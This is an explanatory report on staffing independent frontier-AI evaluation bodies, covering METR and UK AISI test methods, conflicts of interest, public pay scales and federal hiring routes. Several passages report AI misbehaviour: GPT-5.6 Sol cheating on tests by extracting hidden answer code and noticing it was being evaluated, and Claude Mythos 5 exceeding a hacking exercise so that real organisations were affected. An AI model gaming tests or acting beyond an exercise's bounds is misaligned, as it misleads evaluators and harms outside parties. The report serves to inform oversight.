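# Recruiting, Training and Keeping Independent AI Evaluators

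## Who evaluates frontier AI and why staffing matters

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI models, or checks a developer's safety claims and practices, and reports the findings. Most public concern is about frontier AI, the most capable models, which come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evaluators look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model might act against its operators' wishes. Developers run such tests on their own models. Evaluation by another organisation is usually called third-party evaluation.

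AI companies keep many details of how they build and guard their models confidential, often for good reason, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Other industries handle this problem with independent auditors, who review non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for doing the same in AI. Such a system depends heavily on its auditors, who need the skill to find what the developer missed and enough independence to report it. Many people with that skill have worked for the companies being evaluated, or may want to.

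### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was about to release.

METR (2026) began by agreeing on terms of access with OpenAI, including a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual guardrails) through an API, which let METR's own software send tasks to both. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk. Terms differ between evaluations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) worked unpaid, had ten business days of API access, and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it through scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and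 an interview with a staff member. Whoever negotiates such terms needs to know some law, to see what the company could later suppress, and a good deal about machine learning, to know what to ask for. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so an evaluator without the unguarded version can end up measuring refusals instead of capability.

Evaluators then choose what to test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts with risk modelling, which traces how an ability could lead to real-world harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, gives the example of an inexperienced attacker, whose limited experience the test prompts should reflect. Performance also varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one is weak evidence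 about performance in another. Choosing what to test requires specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and often sensitive information about who might attack and how.

AISI's tests come in several forms. Automated question sets are quick to run and cover a lot of ground. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with an alternative such as an internet search. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol were agent tasks in software, each rated by how long it takes a human. Evaluators have to recruit those humans and decide how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to make them try hard, so the job requires experimental design as well as programming. Good test material can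 also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026.

Running the tests is mostly engineering. METR built a platform called Hawk to run evaluations at very large scale in the cloud and released it for others to use, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). AISI estimated that light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the deepest kind takes several weeks, not counting checks and reporting. The engineers also need to know security, because the model under test may be good at escaping the test environment. UK AISI once gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet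 access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The hardest judgements are about what the scores mean. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the evaluator failed to draw it out. To guard against the latter, AISI's staff vary the prompts, train the model further on the subject, break its safeguards and build software around it. They practise on separate tasks from the ones they score, because practising on the scored tasks would inflate the result. Even so, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the full extent of a model's abilities.

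METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheated attempts are excluded. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. No formula can determine which estimate to believe, and readers of the final report depend on the evaluator to examine the transcripts closely enough to notice the cheating.

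A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a for-profit evaluator, found that the same model voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises a related gap in what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but the company published little on how far, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Evaluators at this stage draw on statistics, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings)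 and patience with long transcripts.

AI does not yet relieve the shortage of people who can evaluate frontier AI. For METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), models designed new evaluations and METR researchers scored them. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because they were scoring models that might replace them, it would be good to see outsiders repeat the exercise.

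The last stage is the report. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the result as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic had similar power over a review of its August 2026 risk report. It could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Evaluators at this stage have to write plainly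 and be willing to argue with a company whose cooperation they will need for the next evaluation.

### Who employs evaluators

Governments employ some evaluators directly. UK AISI has built up its testing staff since November 2023 and, before it was renamed, described them as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. A state body can also use national security information in its tests that a private group would not have. The American counterpart is CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI, and it has struggled to keep its leaders. The European Commission's AI Office both regulates and evaluates, and it buys in part of its expertise, including technical assistance from METR on judging the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

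METR is the best documented of the nonprofits. Donations fund most of its work, but it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to a Business Insider story that the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff. By comparison, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter on the pace of AI that July, according to the same story.

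Among private firms, Apollo Research and EquiStamp specialise in evaluation, while Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, tests AI systems for clients alongside its other business. Twelve research organisations, including METR, belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

### Where the demand comes from

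The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and it allows the AI Office to run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In the United States, the states have acted first. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 under which outside auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises (Irwin, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026). New York's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from their AI safety act before the governor signed it. In September, California enacted one law that sets standards for the organisations that would employ evaluators and another that creates a registry of evaluators (CalMatters, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026).

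A Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in November, goes furthest. It would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If it covered five companies with one model each, they would need five audits and fifteen risk evaluations a year.

The companies have also added to the demand for evaluators. After AI agents under test attacked real websites in 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed those calls, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) treats access to company operations as something key companies have now committed to. Under an arrangement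 announced in October, six METR staff, about one in six of its August headcount, were due to receive such access.

People in the field doubt that there are enough evaluators to meet all this. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger, but cannot find the people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "very few people" are asking and able to answer the technical and governance questions. Barnes is recruiting and Frazier teaches some of the skills, so neither is neutral, but nobody in these accounts describes a surplus. More staff would not solve every problem. The testers who spoke to Axios complained that they had days where they once had weeks, that computing costs were rising, and that they had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. Those limits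 come largely from the companies, which grant access voluntarily.

### The tension between recruitment and independence

The people best able to evaluate a frontier AI company are often its former employees, and some are its future employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to AI companies and safety officials, the research community has always been small and close-knit, and company staff are well suited to evaluating models. It also reports examples of these close ties. An Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That rules out one possible influence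 on the findings, but it doesn't solve the general problem that such ties are common in the field.

Critics see these ties as disqualifying. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a revolving door between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum's members, along with shared funders and board members. These connections cannot show that anyone softened a finding. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, gave an account that is closer to evidence of pressure. She told CalMatters that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

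A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias an evaluator's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the company under test offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between an overseeing body and the companies it oversees. Barnes, for instance, left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, which now tests OpenAI's models.

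The usual remedies for conflicts of interest all make recruitment harder. Recusal means staying out of a piece of work because of a conflict. A former Anthropic engineer, for example, would sit out a review of Anthropic, so the review would lose the person who knows the company's systems best. Divestment means selling or giving up a financial holding. A researcher with OpenAI shares would sell them before joining a government institute, which can be expensive for someone whose pay came largely in shares. A cooling-off period bars certain jobs or contacts for a fixed time after a person leaves a post. An official who has tested a company's models might have to wait a year before working there, and anyone who hopes to join a frontier company eventually will see that wait as a reason not to take the official post.

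How an institute recruits can also affect its independence. An institute that hires straight from the companies, offers short appointments and lets people return afterwards will fill its posts sooner, but with staff who have friends, shares or job prospects at the firms they judge. Training newcomers who have never worked at a frontier company avoids some of this, but it is slow, and the same companies will want to hire them once they are trained.

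### Whether evaluation is a profession

Accountants who audit public companies face similar pressure, since the client pays them. But they belong to a profession, which, unlike an ordinary job, has shared training, entry standards, a career path that does not depend on the client's goodwill, and enforceable ethical rules, so an auditor who distorts the figures can lose the right to practise.

AI evaluation has only parts of this. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, found that AI audits were poorly defined and lacked widely used standards. AEF-1 and California's two laws are attempts to fill that gap. But evaluators have no common course of training. They also need no licence to enter the field, so the association of evaluators that published AEF-1 can set out conditions but cannot bar anyone from practising. METR, UK AISI and the private firms offer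 careers, but they are small employers compared with the companies they test, and for many evaluators the obvious next job is at one of those companies.

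## The pay gap with AI companies and ways to narrow it

Frontier AI companies pay engineers both salary and equity (shares, options or similar stakes in the company). Employees usually earn an equity grant in stages over about four years, which is called vesting. Governments can raise salaries if the law allows it, and nonprofits can if their donors give enough, but neither can offer equity.

### What comparable posts pay

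*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, March 2026) puts the median software engineer's pay at AI companies above $500,000 a year. The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cites the Anthropic page on Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay. Totals on that site normally combine salary, equity and bonuses, so the figure is not comparable with a public salary unless the equity is taken out. The brief also mentions reported offers from Meta of up to $1.5 billion, but those went to a handful of star researchers and don't show what an ordinary evaluator gives up.

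CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, NIST advertised an evaluation post there at $120,579 to $195,200. Its February advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), offered $121,785 to $197,200. The top of the December range was also the 2025 maximum for the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff below executive rank. So CAISSI already offers its most senior recruits about as much as the ordinary rules permit, but it still has trouble finding them. NIST advertised the February post under a fast-track hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

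METR (2026) offers $285,548 to $428,581 for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience, and up to $503,116 for a member of its technical staff, with "much higher" pay possible for exceptional researchers. Its lowest salary is 45% above CAISSI's highest, and the two recruit in the same area, since CAISSI has an office in San Francisco and METR is in nearby Berkeley. METR aims to be competitive with local technology companies "excluding equity", so its pay scale is also a rough guide to company salaries.

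The UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* gives a salary scale of £65,000 to £145,000 across five levels. The institute expected to fill the post at £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. About half of this is a "technical allowance" on top of a civil service base salary. The institute tells applicants that the allowance is normal pay that staff can spend as they like, but the employer's generous pension contribution (28.97%) applies only to the base. On a base of £44,195, that contribution is about £12,800 a year.

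Without the allowance, AISI would pay about the same as neighbouring institutions. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026), a London post at the UK's national institute for AI research, offered £45,505 to £51,241, close to the base salary alone at AISI's £85,000 to £95,000 level. Even with the allowance, AISI's advertised pay has not risen at its top three levels. JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*, a copy of an AISI advertisement from about April 2025, lists the same totals for them as the 2026 advertisement. At Level 5, the base salary rose by £2,235 and the allowance fell by the same amount. Recruits got a slightly better pension, but inflation reduced the real value of their pay.

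The EU AI Office has hired technology specialists mainly as contract agents. The European Commission pays contract agents according to grade and experience, and has no separate scale for AI specialists. Contract agents pay EU tax instead of national income tax, and most who move from abroad receive about 16% extra. Even the top of the contract-agent scale is below METR's lowest salary.

### A four-year example

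Take an engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area with ten years' experience, who could work for a frontier company, METR or CAISSI without moving house. Over four years, the cost to her of choosing the public-interest job is:

**Net cost = 4 × (company salary − other salary) + company equity vesting over the four years − value she places on the mission**

The last term is the most money she would give up to do the public-interest job instead of the company one. It covers everything she prefers about the public-interest job, including its influence and its access to models. If the net cost is zero or less, she takes that job.

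In this example, the company pays her a salary of $300,000 and grants her $800,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years. This comes to $500,000 a year, in line with the Levels.fyi figure, but the split between salary and shares is an assumption. METR is also assumed to match the salary, which is near the bottom of its range for an engineer of her experience. CAISSI pays its 2026 maximum of $197,200. The last column shows CAISSI using a special NIST power, described below, to pay her roughly $290,000, about the same as the Vice President's official salary. The table leaves out tax, bonuses, pensions, pay rises and changes in the share price.

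| Over four years | Company | METR | CAISSI, ordinary maximum | CAISSI, special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $788,800 | $1,160,000 |
| Equity | $800,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $788,800 | $1,160,000 |
| Gap before mission | – | $800,000 | $1,211,200 | $840,000 |
| Equity's share of the gap | – | 100% | 66% | 95% |

She would have to value the mission at about $303,000 a year to accept CAISSI's ordinary maximum salary, which is less than that. The special power would reduce the figure to $210,000, almost the same as for METR, and nearly all of the remaining gap is equity.

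How the company splits her pay between salary and shares doesn't affect the total gap, but it affects how much of the gap comes from equity. If the company paid $400,000 in salary and $100,000 a year in shares, equity would make up a third of the gap at CAISSI's ordinary maximum, and higher federal salaries could do more to close it. The total gap also depends on the share price. If her shares doubled in value before she sold them, the gap at CAISSI's ordinary maximum would grow from $1.2 million to $2 million, and if they became worthless, it would shrink to about $411,000.

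A new hire is also easier to recruit than an established employee whose shares have risen in value. Suppose instead that she has been at the company for two years, half of her $800,000 grant has yet to vest, and the share price has tripled. If she leaves, she gives up $1.2 million in shares over the next two years, rather than the $400,000 they would have been worth at the original price. A boom in AI shares therefore makes it hardest to recruit the people who know the companies' current systems. It also makes some employees rich enough from vested shares that they no longer need the money. They may be the most likely recruits, although a government post could require them to sell shares that create a conflict of interest.

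### Legal powers to pay more

The US government already pays some specialists well above the General Schedule. Most government-wide exceptions need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and Congress has created other exceptions for particular agencies.

| Pay power | Who may use it | Ceiling | Does an AI evaluation body have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special rates for hard-to-fill occupations | Federal agencies, with OPM approval | $197,200 in 2026 | No use to CAISSI, which already pays up to this |
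| Bonuses | Federal agencies; OPM approval needed above 25% of salary | $250,600 in total pay (2025) | Yes, CAISSI |
| Critical position pay | Federal agencies, with OPM approval for each post | $250,600 (2025), or more if the President approves | Only if the Commerce Department applies |
| Critical technical experts | Commerce Secretary, for NIST | Vice President's salary, about $290,000 | Yes, but NIST has only 15 places |
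| Financial regulators' own scales | Bank regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a few others | Each regulator sets its own | No |
| 21st Century Cures Act | Food and Drug Administration, for work on medical products | President's salary, $400,000 | No |
| Cybersecurity Talent Management System | Department of Homeland Security | Normally the Vice President's salary; about $376,000 in special cases | No |
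| Technical allowance | UK AISI | £145,000 including base salary | Yes, UK AISI |

Bonuses are the quickest option because they need no new law. A General Schedule employee at the 2025 maximum of $195,200 could receive a 25% bonus, worth $48,800. With OPM's approval, an agency can offer 50%, but the limit on total pay would cut the bonus to $55,400. If the engineer in the example received $250,600 a year, her four-year pay gap would narrow by a little over $200,000.

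Critical position pay is for jobs that demand exceptional expertise and matter greatly to an agency's mission. Salvador and colleagues suggest that OPM extend it to certain AI roles. They also propose a new power to hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual rules, modelled on the Pentagon's power to hire "highly qualified experts".

CAISI's best existing option is NIST's power to hire critical technical experts, which Congress granted in 2022. Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Secretary set aside the normal rules on appointments and pay for these experts. But NIST has only 15 such positions for all its work, which also includes computer chips and quantum physics, and the power expires in August 2027. CAISI's advertised salaries have not exceeded the ordinary maximum.

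Several bills would loosen these limits. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISSI 15 expert places and authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft that Obernolte had written with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, would set no limit on the number of experts, authorise $100 million a year for three years, and let the centre charge fees to large AI developers. Both the House bill and the joint draft would keep the Vice President's salary as the pay ceiling.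 A Senate bill would extend NIST's existing power through 2035, according to a summary in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

Congress has given some other agencies more freedom over pay. It let the main bank regulators set their own pay in 1989 and later gave the same freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These regulators compete for staff with banks and law firms, and they must try to keep their pay in line with one another. Several are funded by fees from the firms they oversee, so raising pay does not take money from other public spending. The Department of Homeland Security's system, in use since 2021, sets pay by a person's cybersecurity skills instead of the grade of the job. The Cures Act ceiling of $400,000 a year would help CAISI most, cutting the four-year gap in the example by two-thirds, to $400,000.

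A higher pay ceiling helps only if an employer has money and vacancies. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2026. Even if the centre spent all of it on salaries, leaving nothing for benefits or computing, it could afford only 50 people at its ordinary maximum or 34 at the Vice President's salary. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

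The British civil service has a pay framework that lets departments pay digital specialists more than other staff of the same grade. UK AISI's research posts are outside even that framework, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. AISI's top salary of £145,000 may be partly due to Treasury guidance that, from 2018, required ministers to approve most new public salaries of £150,000 or more. An institute that wants to hire quickly has good reason to stay below that threshold.

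### Whether higher public pay has worked

The best evidence comes from public jobs that have little to do with AI. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that recruited community development workers and randomly assigned each recruitment site a wage of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and previous earnings, and they were no less drawn to public service. They were also more likely to accept an offer. The researchers estimated that a 10% rise in pay increased the supply of workers by about 20%.

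In *Would Higher Salaries Keep Teachers in High-Poverty Schools?*, Clotfelter, Glennie, Ladd and Vigdor (2008) examined whether a bonus helped retain teachers in North Carolina. The state paid an extra $1,800 a year to qualified teachers of mathematics, science and special education in certain struggling schools. The researchers compared turnover before and after the bonus began, and between teachers and schools that did and did not qualify. Turnover among the targeted teachers fell by 17%. Teachers with mathematical and scientific training resemble AI evaluators in that they have better-paid alternatives elsewhere.

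Higher pay can also deter good candidates. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that when recruiters in Uganda presented a village health post as better paid, people took it to be less about helping the community, and those with a strong wish to help were less likely to apply. This risk seems small for AI evaluators. The Mexican result points the other way, and a salary of $290,000 is unlikely to suggest that a job is for people who mainly want money when the same work would earn $500,000 elsewhere.

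None of these studies can predict how many engineers CAISSI would gain. Raising pay from its ordinary maximum to the Vice President's salary would be a 47% increase, which the Mexican estimate implies would roughly double the supply of recruits. But the engineer in the example would still give up $210,000 a year. A raise that leaves public pay far below what AI companies offer may attract fewer people than one that closes the gap.

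A 1986 law required NIST to design and test an alternative personnel system with OPM, and to have a contractor evaluate the results every year. Congress extended the system indefinitely in 1996, and it now covers CAISSI's staff. It ties pay to performance and gives managers more freedom in setting it, but CAISSI's advertised salaries still stop at the General Schedule maximum. The system's survival suggests that this freedom was useful, but it doesn't show what effect higher pay would have.

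Matching salaries does not end the shortage of evaluators. METR pays salaries close to those of technology companies and still cannot find the people it wants, as its founder Beth Barnes has said. This may be because AI companies also offer equity, or because few people meet METR's high standards. UK AISI pays far less than METR, yet its research staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that they joined for reasons other than money.

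### Whether government has to match equity

The case against higher public salaries is that government can never match company equity, so it will lose the best people anyway. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that people with the skills to test AI could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. In the example, paying the Vice President's salary still leaves a gap of $840,000, which grows to $1.64 million if the shares double. Higher salaries are also politically harder to defend, because an engineer on $290,000 would earn more than the official salary of a cabinet secretary.

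This would be a strong objection if government had to hire the median engineer, but CAISSI needs only a few dozen people and can choose them from among those who care most about the work. It needs enough people who value the mission at more than the pay gap, and each cut in the gap adds a few more. Filling fifteen expert posts would take about one in 87 of the roughly 1,300 company employees who signed July's open letter on the pace of AI. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up $840,000, though, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would accept that loss.

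Government can also offer things that a company does not. UK AISI promises its researchers early access to models from several developers, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. An engineer at OpenAI can study OpenAI's models in depth but rarely gets to study a competitor's that closely. The government job may therefore be more interesting to someone who wants to know how dangerous frontier AI is as a whole.

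But the companies also recruit on mission. A researcher who believes she can make AI safer from inside Anthropic may see no extra value in working for CAISSI, or may even prefer the company on moral grounds. Relying on mission also affects who applies. People willing to give up a million dollars to test AI probably already think it is dangerous, and a company that receives a bad report could use that to question the evaluators' impartiality.

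The value of the mission also depends on how a government treats its institute. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its February recruits faced a possible trial year, after which they would lose their jobs unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. Engineers have less reason to accept a lower salary if they can't expect to publish their findings and keep their jobs. Stable leadership and freedom to publish would cost far less than matching equity. Without them, a higher salary would have to compensate for a weaker mission as well as the lack of shares.

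## Hiring routes, fixed-term posts and staff turnover

For an engineer willing to work for public pay, the route into a public body affects how long she waits for an offer, how long she can stay and how easily a later government can remove her.

### Routes into a US evaluation body

In December 2025, CAISI invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Federal hiring takes several forms, and experts can also join on loan or through fellowships, so a candidate has roughly six routes.

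| Route | Time to hire | Length of stay | Who pays | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | About 100 days on average across government | Usually permanent | The agency | Non-specialists do the first screening |
| Direct hire | Shorter, because nobody scores the applicants | Permanent or fixed-term | The agency | Needs a recognised shortage of candidates and a funded vacancy |
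| Fixed-term excepted post | Varies, as the agency designs its own process | Up to four years | The agency | A new president can drop the work |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | As long as the two employers need to agree terms | Up to two years, renewable for two more | Agency and lender, by negotiation | Companies cannot lend, and lenders want their staff back |
| Guest researcher | Depends on the outside employer | Often a year, renewable | Outside employer, often with agency money | Low pay and weak ties to the agency |
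| Fellowship | Fixed application rounds, then placement | Usually one or two years | A foundation or the agency | Few places, and a donor may have its own interests |

In ordinary competition, human resources staff score the applications, veterans get preference, and the manager chooses from the candidates with the best scores. An agency is most likely to lose a good evaluator during scoring, because the scorers rarely know machine learning. *Staffing Plan* (2025), a template that OPM gave agencies, also ties new permanent (career) appointments to an annual plan that must fit the administration's priorities, and has a Strategic Hiring Committee oversee hiring.

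Direct-hire authority removes the scoring of applicants. For CAISI's February 2026 post, NIST committed to referring everyone who met the minimum requirements to the selecting official, without ranking them or giving veterans preference. The requirements were still fairly rigid, since applicants needed a year of specialised experience at a set level and a degree did not count. They also had to pass a drug test. Anyone who answered the four optional questions had to certify that they had not used AI to do so.

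Agencies don't always use direct hire, the faster route, when they have it. OPM extended it to AI posts across government after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. Over the following months, only about 30% of federal advertisements for AI-related jobs used it, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

Excepted posts fall outside the competitive system, so an agency can adjust the qualifications and hire for a limited period. OPM allowed posts of up to four years for people carrying out Biden's order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the official reason for any such post. The competitive system also allows fixed terms. CAISI's February post combined direct hire with an appointment that NIST could extend to four years without a new competition.

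The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. A borrowed researcher remains employed by the lender, and the two organisations negotiate who pays her. Because the lender sets her salary, it can exceed the federal pay ceiling. The National Science Foundation has relied on borrowed academics for decades to help run its grant programmes. Its inspector general reported in 2013 that they cost more than permanent staff would, partly because their universities paid them more.

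A machine learning professor can therefore work at CAISSI on loan from her university, but a Google engineer cannot do the same, because the Act does not cover companies. This prevents a company's current employees from judging their employer's models while on loan, but it also rules out many of the people with the most recent experience. Qualifying nonprofits could lend evaluators, but some, such as METR, are already short of them. Federal ethics rules still apply to people on loan.

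Guest researchers work alongside federal staff but are employed by another organization. NIST advertised a one-year, renewable post of this kind in its AI Technology Group, which is separate from CAISSI. It paid $80,000, with no help with moving costs. NIST also makes awards to universities, which then employ researchers to work with its staff. For example, Morgan State University's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Researcher* helps draft NIST's contributions to standards bodies. The arrangement avoids much of the federal hiring process, but $80,000 is about a third less than CAISSI's lowest advertised salary, so it mainly suits people early in their careers.

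According to NIST, the Applied Systems team at CAISSI also takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, a fellowship run through the National Academies with application rounds in February and August. In September 2026 it was the only route still open on CAISSI's careers page, because no team was hiring staff. Other fellowships are privately funded. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices, largely with money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that also funds much AI safety research. Such fellows cost an agency little, but an evaluation body that depended on them would have to justify having its staff paid by a donor with strong views on AI.

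### Three recruitment drives

The National AI Talent Surge, the largest American attempt to bring AI specialists into government, began with Biden's 2023 order. In the month after the order, specialist recruitment programmes received, on average, 288% more AI applications than in comparable earlier periods. By the end of March 2024, the government had hired at least 172 people, more than 150 of them directly by agencies. The White House put the total at over 200 by July. Agencies planned to hire 500 more by September 2025, not counting the Pentagon, and said they would need another 350.

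The task force's count of 200 covered "AI and AI-enabling roles", a category that included lawyers, product managers and recruiters, so not all 200 were evaluators. The count relied on numbers that agencies reported themselves.

During the surge, the government attracted applicants faster than it could hire them. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House unit of senior technologists, received 507 applications from people with AI-related expertise but had made only one AI hire by the end of March. By contrast, at a hiring fair the previous autumn, 32 agencies advertised about 100 jobs to 4,500 people and made over a hundred hires. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force said fairs let agencies recruit together from a stronger pool. At some fairs, agencies made tentative offers on the spot. A small body such as CAISSI could do the same by interviewing many candidates over a few days and filling several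 posts from one advertisement.

Many recruits also joined agencies that were not ready for them. The task force's report includes a survey of 161 federal employees, about half of whom said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI.

When Trump took office, many of those hired in the surge were still in trial periods, during which an agency can dismiss staff with little process. During 2025, agencies dismissed people in trial periods, paid others to leave and restricted most hiring, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That February, Frazier warned in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) that a reported plan to fire all NIST employees in trial periods would damage the government's AI capacity.

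The programmes behind the surge also suffered. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps both belonged to the General Services Administration, which lost 40% of its workforce between October 2024 and April 2026, according to Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). The Digital Corps had promised its fellows permanent federal jobs after two years, so those who started in summer 2024 would have been due theirs in 2026. Trump turned the U.S. Digital Service into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. There seems to be no public count of how many people from the surge remain in government.

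OPM announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, after a year of cuts, aiming to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Partner companies, including Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to consider people for jobs when their terms ended, and could nominate their own employees to work in government temporarily. Business of Government reported that OPM had added cybersecurity jobs by April 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, has since become one of the force's four leaders, and that it has no statutory authority.

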